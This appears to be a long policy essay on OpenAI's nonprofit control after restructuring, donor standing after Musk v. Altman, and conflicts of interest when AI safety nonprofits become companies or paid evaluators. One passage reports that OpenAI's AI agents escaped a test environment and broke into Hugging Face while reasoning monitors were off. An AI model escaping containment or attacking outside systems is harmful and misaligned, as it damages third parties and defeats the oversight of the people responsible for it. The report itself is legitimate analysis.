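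The Conversation reports that the charity shortened its mission in its 2024 tax return, which no longer says that its AI should benefit humanity "safely". A tax return has less legal force than the founding documents, and the safety duties that OpenAI accepted in 2025 are much more specific than the deleted word. But those documents don't define safety either, so the directors decide what it requires.

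### The same people on both boards

When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it wanted to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together.

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince, the heads of two financial companies, to both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that both men's companies are significant OpenAI customers. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and was one of the three directors who approved Ought's sale of Elicit.

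Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors therefore also direct the company. If Kolter and Christiano concluded that the company's board had failed on safety, they would need four more votes to replace it, all from people who sit on that board. A charity that appoints a company's directors normally supervises them from outside, but most of the Foundation's directors would be judging their own work.

The promise of a second Foundation-only director shows how loosely such terms can be applied. California's memorandum says that within a year "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter will serve only on the Foundation's board. This seems to mean that an existing director would leave the company's board, but OpenAI appointed a newcomer, Christiano, and left everyone else in place. Delaware asked only for two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and OpenAI now has them.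 Even *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which is critical of the company, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the minimum, though it complains that the appointment came only six weeks before the deadline.

Christiano is nonetheless a more independent choice than the deadline required. He has warned publicly of a high risk that AI systems will take over, and he knows the technical work. He is therefore more useful on the committee, where specialists can ask awkward questions, than on the board, where he shares the company's responsibilities with nine colleagues.

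The directors who hold both posts must attend yearly training on their separate duties, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a more ordinary conflict of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo own shares. The contract may have been good for OpenAI, but a charity would want directors with no stake on either side for a deal like this.

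### A $167 billion charity

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest US charity by assets. In its first tax filing since the restructuring, it valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, about $167 billion in total. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report of 1 December 2026. The Foundation now has more net assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

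The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. This comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation owned the shares for only two months of 2025 and couldn't easily sell them. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the charity's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the for-profit company started. In 2024 it gave away only $7.6 million.

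The Foundation's giving has since increased quickly. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. The Foundation has also promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI's risks, but has given no timetable.

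If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it would have to distribute roughly $7–8 billion a year. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity, which has no such minimum. The classification also matters for control. If the IRS reclassified the Foundation as a private foundation, its 26% stake would exceed the 20% limit, and it might have to sell shares.

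The charity's grants may not show how well it does its main task. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people focus on the money, but that an equally important question is whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders intended. By that standard, a single decision about whether to stop a dangerous model could matter more than all the grants so far.

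### How supporters and critics judge the control

OpenAI calls its structure the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. It has some grounds for this, since no other large AI company has both a charity that appoints all of its directors and a committee with a contractual power to stop releases. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett, who found it unusual for a minority shareholder to oversee a company this way and expected the committee to play "a pretty active role".

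In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Chan Loui similarly warned after the May reversal that a charity that only appoints directors has less control than one that manages the business. OpenAI's charity could previously intervene in any decision, including those on prices and partnerships, but now has to work through a board that also owes duties to other shareholders.

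By September 2026 the coalition had become more worried about how the company was overseen in practice than about the terms. It found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". If he sees the nonprofit's work this way, the committee's part-time directors are probably the only people exercising its control over the company.

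The coalition's main example is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning weren't running on those tests.

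Nobody has said publicly whether anyone told the committee's members about the warnings, so this doesn't prove that the committee failed. Its best-known power, halting a release, was of little use because the model was still in testing. Its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked for safer tests, but it would have needed someone inside the company to report the June activity, or staff of its own to find it. The memorandum's most important promise may therefore be free access to the company's people and information, and the agreement that spells it out isn't public.

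On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the attack. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has ruled on them. Bonta could have brought such claims against any AI company, because they don't depend on charity law. But a year after he accepted OpenAI's promises, he evidently didn't think the Foundation's oversight had been enough.

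Some critics want him to reopen the deal itself. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced in May that more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations had asked him to do so, citing evidence from the Musk trial.

### What a stock market listing would test

OpenAI said on 9 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to go public. It added that this might take a while because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility*, 2026). Brockman said at a conference in November that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). The company now aims for the first half of that year.

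OpenAI is also having trouble raising money. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, says that OpenAI wanted $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and hadn't completed the round. Its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion. A company in this position is less able to refuse investors who ask for changes to its structure.

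The Class N shares are the most important protection to watch. OpenAI could go public without changing them, as Anthropic did with its trust's special shares, and investor demand for Anthropic suggests that investors would accept this. To weaken the shares, OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval and would have to give California 21 days' notice. An ordinary listing that left control and the mission unchanged isn't among the events that require notice to California. Delaware's attorney general would get advance notice only of significant changes in governance.

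Issuing new shares also reduces the Foundation's stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which would have cut a 26% stake to about 22%, and a listing would cut it further. The Foundation's right to appoint directors doesn't depend on the size of its stake, but its ability to resist a two-thirds vote to remove one does. A listing could therefore make removal easier under the rules but less common, because thousands of public shareholders would be harder to unite than a few large funds.

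A stock market listing would let investors with much smaller stakes challenge the mission-only rule. The stake needed to sue over the directors' balancing duty would fall from about $25 billion, at the valuation OpenAI is now seeking, to $2 million. An investor angry about a delayed model couldn't easily challenge a decision that the directors made on safety grounds, because the company's certificate requires them to ignore profit in such decisions. But the investor could argue that the delay had nothing to do with safety. A court might then have to decide what "safety and security" covers, which OpenAI and the attorneys general have so far left open.

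The committee's approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company, and the coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right will remain in force after the listing. The prospectus should settle some of this, because OpenAI will have to describe its share classes, its directors' conflicts of interest and any agreement that could stop it from selling its main product. Anthropic's filing disclosed the rule for ending its trust, which critics had sought for years, and OpenAI's could disclose the terms of the warrant and the committee's powers.

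## Who can enforce the purpose for which donations were given

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could extract promises from OpenAI because state law puts them in charge of protecting charitable assets. Donors have much weaker rights. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its largest early donors, sued to enforce the charity's purpose in *Musk v. Altman*. He lost in May 2026 because he had filed the case too late, and the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him.

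### The attorney general and everyone else

A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who wastes its money, but an AI safety charity is meant to help nearly everyone, so it has no specific beneficiaries who could sue. The state attorney general therefore sues on the public's behalf, and can demand records, ask a court to block or undo a sale, seek the removal of directors and make insiders repay what they took.

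A charity's own directors can sue too, though those who approved a bad deal rarely will. In California, someone without standing (the legal right to bring a case) can ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf. Courts limit who can sue because charities would otherwise spend donations defending themselves against anyone who disliked their decisions.

Whether donors can enforce the purpose of their gifts depends on the state and the terms of the gift. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case, traced California's rule in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust there. The California Supreme Court then let people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, sue as well. The court saw practical problems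 in leaving all enforcement to the attorney general, and little danger that trustees would bring harassing lawsuits, since they are few and already responsible for the charity.

Donors later gained more power to enforce the terms of their gifts. The Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often follow, didn't include donors among those who could enforce a charitable trust in 1959, but its 2012 edition did. In 2005, a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a chair in heart and chest surgery that it had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The foundation sued because the university hadn't hired anyone qualified to fill the chair. The gift agreement said that the money would move to another medical school if UCLA broke the conditions.

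But under the 2012 rules, a gift creates a trust that the donor can enforce only if it is for a specific purpose, even one as broad as medical research, rather than for the charity's general purposes. Much of the money in this field would probably not qualify. The Future of Life Institute's $358,000 grant to Ought was for general support, and so was Open Philanthropy's second grant to Apollo. Many other states give donors weaker rights, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* describes enforcement by state officials, rather than donors, as the conventional legal position.

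### What a donor can put in writing

The simplest protection is a restricted gift, which the charity may spend only on a stated purpose, such as publishing tests of AI models. Donors get a much better argument that they have standing to sue, but the charity loses flexibility. If $2 million of its $3 million is restricted, it has only $1 million for rent, management and anything new, and it normally needs the donor's consent or a court's approval to change the purpose. The restriction protects only unspent money, so once the charity has paid for the research, the donor may have nothing left to enforce unless the terms also cover the results.

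A donor can also require the charity to report any plan to sell its main project or move its staff to a company. The charity would only have to send a letter, and the requirement would add one line to a grant agreement like the MacArthur Foundation's. Notice also helps the charity because it starts the time limit for any lawsuit, so a charity that told its donors everything can expect their claims to expire after a few years.

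A repayment clause is stronger and much more expensive. Suppose three donors each give $1 million on condition that the charity pay it back if its main project becomes a company. If the charity sold its software for $2 million, the value in the earlier example, it would owe $3 million, so it can't afford to sell. If each clause instead claimed a tenth of the price, the charity would pay out $600,000 and keep $1.4 million.

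This money shouldn't go to the donor, who can lose the tax deduction if there is a realistic chance of getting the gift back. The UCLA agreement avoided the problem by naming other medical schools as recipients. A donor to AI safety could name another safety charity.

In practice, a repayment clause may help mainly by giving the donor a say before a sale, when the buyer's lawyers find the clause and ask the donor to waive it. But the buyer may treat the clause as a debt and offer less, or ask for the waiver so late that the donor feels obliged to agree. A charity with many small donors can't negotiate with each one, so these clauses make sense mainly for large grants.

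### What Musk gave and what he asked for

Musk had no such clause. Fortune (2025) reports that Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, answered that the relationship between Musk and Sam Altman was "built on trust".

Sources differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. Toberoff's side put it at about $45 million, and *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (Varona, 2025) gives over $44 million. By the 2026 trial the figure was about $38 million. According to the judge's January ruling, Musk gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million (a third of the $38 million) towards OpenAI's office rent up to September 2020.

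Musk gave almost none of this directly to OpenAI. He first gave through YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor at the time, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that he therefore lacked standing, and that he would have lacked it even if he had given directly. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments. Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI, and they had done so. She reasoned that many charitable trusts would be significantly harder to enforce if donors lost standing by using an intermediary. Her ruling matters in AI safety, where many gifts pass through sponsors and donor-advised funds.

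Although OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, the judge also applied California's rules, because the nonprofit had built up its assets and worked in California. Donors to Ought, another Delaware charity based in California, could make the same argument. However, this is one trial judge's decision, and other judges don't have to follow it.

Musk said he gave to OpenAI on two conditions, that it would be open source and that it would stay a nonprofit. In March 2025 the judge called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", and later left it to a trial to decide whether he had set those conditions. The best evidence for Musk came from 2017, when he told his co-founders that he would stop funding them unless they committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In private notes in November 2017, president Greg Brockman wrote that if they became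 a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". In March 2018 a Microsoft executive, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans.

OpenAI also had strong evidence. Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and his co-founders testified that he had demanded control. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said the money was given without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). With no signed agreement, jurors would have had to decide based on recollections and a handful of emails.

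Two of Musk's claims against OpenAI reached trial. One was breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets against the purpose for which donors gave them. The other was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit at somebody else's expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

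### The verdict and the three-year clock

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days of testimony, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that both claims had been filed too late. Under the verdict form they had to stop there, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken a trust. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

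In California a donor has three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. The limit for an unjust enrichment claim like Musk's was two years. The time runs from when the donor discovered the breach or had reason to discover it. Musk filed his federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021.

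| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk suspects that his co-founders want a start-up and threatens to stop giving |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for a for-profit company |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI |
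| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable trust claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |
| October 2025 | OpenAI replaces capped profits with ordinary shares |

Musk had some support for his argument that the breach wasn't complete, or that he wasn't aware of it, until the 2023 investment. OpenAI had moved all of its employees and substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property to the company, and Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk. Altman also didn't tell him the details of the profit cap. An OpenAI witness put the cap at "north of $250 billion", with the charity sharing in any excess. If that was still the cap in 2025, the charity's old claim would have been worth more than its new 26% stake once OpenAI had paid its owners about $340 billion. According to the same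 ruling, Microsoft's cap on its first $1 billion was $20 billion, a fifth of the figure in The Conversation's report.

Musk had received the draft terms and the draft announcement, and his own message from September 2020 suggests he already knew. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the Daily Journal (*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026) that the verdict was substantive rather than technical, because it meant Musk had saved his claims to use against a competitor. That goes further than the jury did, since the jurors decided when he knew and the verdict form had no question about why he waited.

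The verdict makes it hard for donors to challenge a charity that changes slowly. OpenAI took more than six years to go from its first for-profit company to ordinary shares, over twice the time a donor has to sue. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that nobody had lost anything yet, because the nonprofit was still in control and would collect everything above the cap. By the time the loss was obvious, the jury decided, it was too late for Musk to sue.

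Another donor might have a better chance than Musk of showing that they sued in time. Gonzalez Rogers had refused to rule before trial that the 2019 announcement started the limitation period for Musk, and few donors received as many private warnings as he did. A donor could also argue that a later step, such as the 2025 share exchange, was a separate breach with its own three-year limitation period, but they would need legal advice before relying on that argument.

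A donor is safer treating the first announcement of a for-profit company as the start of the three-year limitation period. The donor can ask the charity in writing what it is transferring and on what terms. If both sides want to talk, they can sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the limitation period while they do.

### The appeal

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He normally can't do that until the trial court has dealt with the whole case, and his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal analysis written after 10 August 2026, says that on 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him appeal early. By then the judge hadn't granted one, and Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November 2026, Infobae's *Un juez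 fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* still reported only that he had said he would appeal.

The judge has appointed a mediator for the remaining claims, so a settlement could end the dispute before any appeal. The reported appeal by Musk's company xAI is in a different case, about trade secrets.

Musk will probably struggle if the appeal goes ahead. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Even if he won, he would only get another chance to prove that a trust existed. Other donors have more reason than Musk to hope for an appeal, because OpenAI could defend its victory by arguing again that donors have no standing, and the appeals court might then decide whether they do.

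### How well states enforce the purpose

Attorneys general have advantages that donors lack. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so the state could have challenged OpenAI's 2019 restructuring long after Musk's deadline to sue had passed. Attorneys general can also intervene before a deal closes, when it is easier to change.

The best-known precedent is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In the early 1990s it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to investors. Because it still owned the rest, its managers argued that it hadn't converted and owed the public nothing. Legislators and consumer groups objected, and the state department that regulated health plans eventually insisted that the charity's full value stay in charitable use. In 1996 about $3 billion in cash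 and shares went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, which still make health grants.

OpenAI's 2019 structure resembled Blue Cross's, with a charity controlling a subsidiary that had outside investors. But Blue Cross needed a state licence to operate, which gave its regulator continuing leverage, and AI companies need no such licence. The Blue Cross settlement was also easier to supervise, because a state has to check only once that a foundation received its shares, whereas OpenAI's safety promises need checking for as long as the company builds AI.

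State charity offices have a few hundred staff in total to oversee well over a million charities, and Delaware needed outside help to review OpenAI. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general to four-year terms, and a successor who cares more about consumer fraud, or about keeping AI jobs in the state, can let the meetings with OpenAI become a formality without breaking any rule.

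Donors can't make the state act. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI but later negotiated his own terms with the company. The best argument for the 2012 rule is that letting donors sue as well would add enforcers at no cost to the state. The risk is that donors may sue for their own advantage. Musk ran a competing AI company when he sued, and the following year he led a $97 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. Requiring donors to show a specific written purpose would keep out many opportunistic lawsuits, but it would also shut out founders and early supporters who, like Musk, trusted each other and wrote little down.

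### Small organisations

OpenAI attracted wide attention, but an attorney general may never hear that a charity with a dozen staff has sold its software, or that a project has left a large fiscal sponsor. Even an office that received notice might reasonably decide that a $2 million sale can wait.

Lawsuits by donors are no substitute for enforcement by the attorney general when gifts are this size. A donor who gave $50,000 could easily spend more than that on lawyers before trial, and any money recovered would go to charity. Donors also have less time to sue. If California's limitation periods apply, a donor who learned of Ought's sale of Elicit in autumn 2023 had until autumn 2026, while the attorney general has until 2033. Apollo's donors may be in a slightly better position than Ought's, because they earmarked their gifts by email. But a gift earmarked for Apollo isn't necessarily a gift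 for nonprofit work, especially since Apollo had said at the start that it might become a company.

The one free option for donors to small groups is to write to the attorney general. A complaint doesn't oblige the office to investigate, but it puts the sale on record with the only official who has ten years to act. It will carry more weight if the donor attaches a grant letter with a specific purpose, the charity's tax return and the name of the person who valued the assets.

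In most small conversions, only the charity's own disinterested directors examine the price before the sale. Funders of these charities would probably get more protection from insisting on two or three independent directors, and on notice before a sale, than from any right to sue afterwards.

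## Arguments for and against becoming a company

Better procedures can make a spinout fairer, but founders still have to decide whether their work belongs in a company. Carol, the main author of Manifund's essay *Don't default to nonprofit*, thinks it often does. Carol treats nonprofits and companies as different legal structures for doing good, and advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. If some can, Carol would consider charging them, and would rely on donations only when none of them can.

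### What a company gains

A company learns within days if customers stop paying, whereas a donor-funded group can wait 3 to 12 months between funding rounds and is then judged by a grantmaker who is guessing what other people need. Manifund is a charity, but it gets similar feedback by charging a 5% fee on donations made through its platform, so its income falls if donors and grantees stop finding it useful.

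That fee also weakens the argument, because it shows that a charity can charge customers too. Apollo Research was still a project of Rethink Priorities when the British government's AI Safety Institute contracted it to develop tests for deception. And many companies have no customers to learn from. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 new AI research companies that raised a combined $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product, and the rest depend on investors' judgement much as charities depend on grantmakers'.

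The argument that companies can raise money faster is stronger. Investors compete to get into a promising round, whereas charities face the "funder chicken" that Manifund complains of, in which each funder waits for others to give. Apollo Research reported in its *18 Month Update* (2024) that it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists and that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. Thirteen months later it announced an oversubscribed investment round.

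Companies can also pay staff in shares. Austin, who worked on the essay with Carol, adds that shares record who deserves credit for a success, and that founders who become rich can fund the next generation of projects. A grantmaker at Longview, a philanthropic organisation, disagreed in the comments, arguing that executives' pay reflects what a board thinks they contribute to profits, and that charities can pay well too, since the head of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year. This reply is more convincing for chief executives than for engineers, because an engineer with an offer from Anthropic compares a charity's salary with a salary plus shares.

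Carol also worries that money for AI safety may grow a hundredfold while the number of trusted grantmakers can't. The Longview commenter replied that venture capital firms invest roughly $4–8 million a year per employee, and Coefficient Giving grants about $5.9 million per employee. The venture capital figure is an AI model's estimate, but if it is close, venture capital handles more money mainly because it employs far more people, and philanthropy could hire more people too.

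### The tax sum

The main financial advantage of a charity is that donors can deduct their gifts. Carol puts its value at 59%. Someone who pays 37% tax has to earn $159 to have $100 left to invest, but can donate the whole $159:

1 / (1 − 0.37) = 1.59

Carol then argues that a 10% higher chance of growing tenfold would be worth "way more" than this. If the organisation otherwise stays the same size, its expected size as a company is

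0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

So the company is ahead by only about 20%. A 6.5% chance of growing tenfold would be enough to match the deduction. The table gives the organisation's expected size for each after-tax dollar that a donor or investor gives up, and shows that the result changes easily with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Charity | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Carol's figures | 1.59 | 1.9 |
| The deduction saves 35% instead of 37% | 1.54 | 1.9 |
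| The donor gives shares that cost almost nothing | 2.43 | 1.9 |
| The company is 31 percentage points likelier to close | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| A sixth of the company's work doesn't serve its purpose | 1.59 | 1.58 |

Since 2026, US federal law has capped the value of the charitable deduction at 35% for the highest earners. Donors in lower tax brackets save less.

Gifts of shares matter most in this field. A donor who sold $100 of shares that had cost almost nothing would pay $23.80 in federal tax on the gain and keep $76.20. Donating the shares instead saves $35 in other tax, so the gift costs the donor $41.20, and the charity receives $2.43 for each dollar the donor gives up. These figures ignore state taxes and the annual limits on deductions. Many Anthropic employees will be in roughly this position, and for their donations Carol's calculation favours giving to the charity.

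But a company can also receive money on which donors have taken a tax deduction, if a donor-advised fund buys a SAFE in it. Private investors seeking a profit wouldn't have donated to a charity anyway, so the tax deduction is no reason to turn them away.

The 10% is the weakest number in the calculation, because Carol offers it only as a hypothetical, without data. The calculation also assumes that an organisation ten times the size is ten times as useful. I think neither the tax deduction nor a guess about growing tenfold should decide the question for most groups.

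### What a company may lose

A company has little reason to do work that no one will pay for, such as publishing a negative result, advising a government for free or developing theory that may take ten years to become useful. Apollo's answer is to keep philanthropic support for its governance work and some of its research, and to put the product in a separate arm. That protects the unprofitable work only as long as donors keep paying for it, and some may hesitate to give to a company that has investors.

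The Longview commenter objected more generally that great profits and great social benefit are both rare, and that an organisation usually has to be obsessed with one to achieve it. Because an organisation can't have two obsessions, the commenter argued, a company that pursues both will probably do well at one and be mediocre at the other. If it is good at its mission and mediocre at making money, it could probably have been a charity. The commenter allowed for exceptions. A tool that monitors AI agents may be one, since both the customer and the public want it to catch an agent before it does damage. But the customer may care mostly about deleted files, while Apollo's purpose is to detect AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals.

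**Investors want growth.** A charity that earned a steady $5 million a year from useful safety tests would be successful, but the same income would disappoint a venture fund. Founders can choose sympathetic investors, as Apollo did, and reserve a board seat for a mission director. They can also become a PBC, though Carol calls that helpful but "definitely not sufficient". Non-dilutive grants already let donors provide seed money and leave the founders with all the shares, at least for companies that can manage without a large funding round.

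**Safety tools can speed up AI development** by helping developers find out why a model misbehaves. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI probably wouldn't have considered that price unless the work had commercial use.

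Staying a charity doesn't remove the risk that safety tools speed up AI development, because tools published for free can help developers just as much. But a company has a stronger incentive to ignore the risk. Apollo, for example, sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents, and will probably earn more from it as companies use more of these agents. Nobody seems to have measured whether such products improve safety more than they speed up development.

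**Past donors paid for private gains.** The usual reply is that the charity sold its assets at an independently assessed value. As far as outsiders can tell, Ought and Apollo did this, but donations build more than software. By the end of 2024, Apollo had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute, and was starting others with Amazon and Microsoft. Donors had paid for much of the work that earned these partnerships. Apollo hasn't said whether its valuers included its reputation.

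### Can a charity grow as large?

Carol says only that companies find it "much easier" to get big, and Apollo gave a similar reason for becoming one. The 2026 grant to Resolution is good evidence against the stronger claim, which people sometimes draw from this, that only companies can grow large.

Resolution is a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to do theoretical and automated research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, the group in Manifund's return calculation, which merged into Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously the institute's chief scientist.

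Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the grant into $108 million of base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) notes that rounds this large normally come from venture capital and that this one was about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI. By August, Resolution had found an office and had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It aims to have 40–80 within two years.

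So a charity with nothing to sell raised many times more than Elicit's $9 million first round, and hired about as fast as a well-funded start-up. FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

Donations look small beside what the largest companies raise. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion, fifty times Resolution's grant. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimates that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had about $21 billion left in late 2025, counting both Moskovitz's fortune and their foundation. That is less than the total the 29 new AI labs raised in two years. A charity can apparently pay for 80 researchers and a lot of computing, but it would struggle to train frontier models on donations.

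The Longview commenter thinks charities' disadvantage will shrink because a large wave of donations should make grants faster and bigger. Some evidence already supports this. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the funder has shortened its investigations and made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks this calendar year. Resolution's base funding also includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. The pledges by Anthropic's founders could add much more. Even before the listing, Transformer put them at nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away.

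Carol doubts that more money will fix slow grantmaking, and suspects that grantmakers hold back because they fear funding harmful or low-quality projects, not because they lack cash. The evidence so far fits both views. Resolution had a famous leader, a merger partner with a track record and a funder that already knew the field, whereas the groups that wait months for $200,000 have none of these. However generous Coefficient Giving is, Resolution still depends on a single grantmaker, though it hopes to raise money from several sources later.

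### Evaluators who judge their clients

An evaluator tests an AI model and reports whether it is dangerous, often at the request of the company that built it. The company chooses the evaluator, agrees on the scope, provides access, reviews the report before publication and decides whether to invite the evaluator back. If one developer provides 40% of an evaluator's income, the risk of losing that income after a harsh report could influence what the evaluator writes, even if nobody offers a bribe.

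On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups as "embedded assessors" who would work inside the company. Apollo and Goodfire are companies, and METR and Transluce (a research lab that studies how AI models behave) are charities. The table compares the three whose terms are clearest.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | PBC | Charity | Charity |
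| Fee from the company it assesses | Generally asks for fair market value | Refuses | Refused for this pilot |
| Other support from that company | No grants or investments outside the contract | Accepts model access and tokens | Accepts computing, devices and workspace |
| Task at OpenAI | Four months on whether models subvert oversight | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
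| Publication | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect | Could not disclose redactions in a July–August 2026 exercise | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

#### Funding and payment

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) was published two months before Apollo announced that it was becoming a company. Under these rules, Apollo refuses work if the fee depends on the result, and staff with a financial interest in a developer can't work on evaluations of that developer. Apollo thinks evaluators should be paid for their work, as they are in older industries that depend on outside testing. Fees also reduce the time its leaders spend asking donors for money.

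The published version of these rules covers grants and investments from the organisations Apollo evaluates but doesn't mention sales, which is a gap now that Apollo has a product. Apollo says it is offering its monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. A developer could therefore be a large Watcher customer when Apollo publishes a critical report on it.

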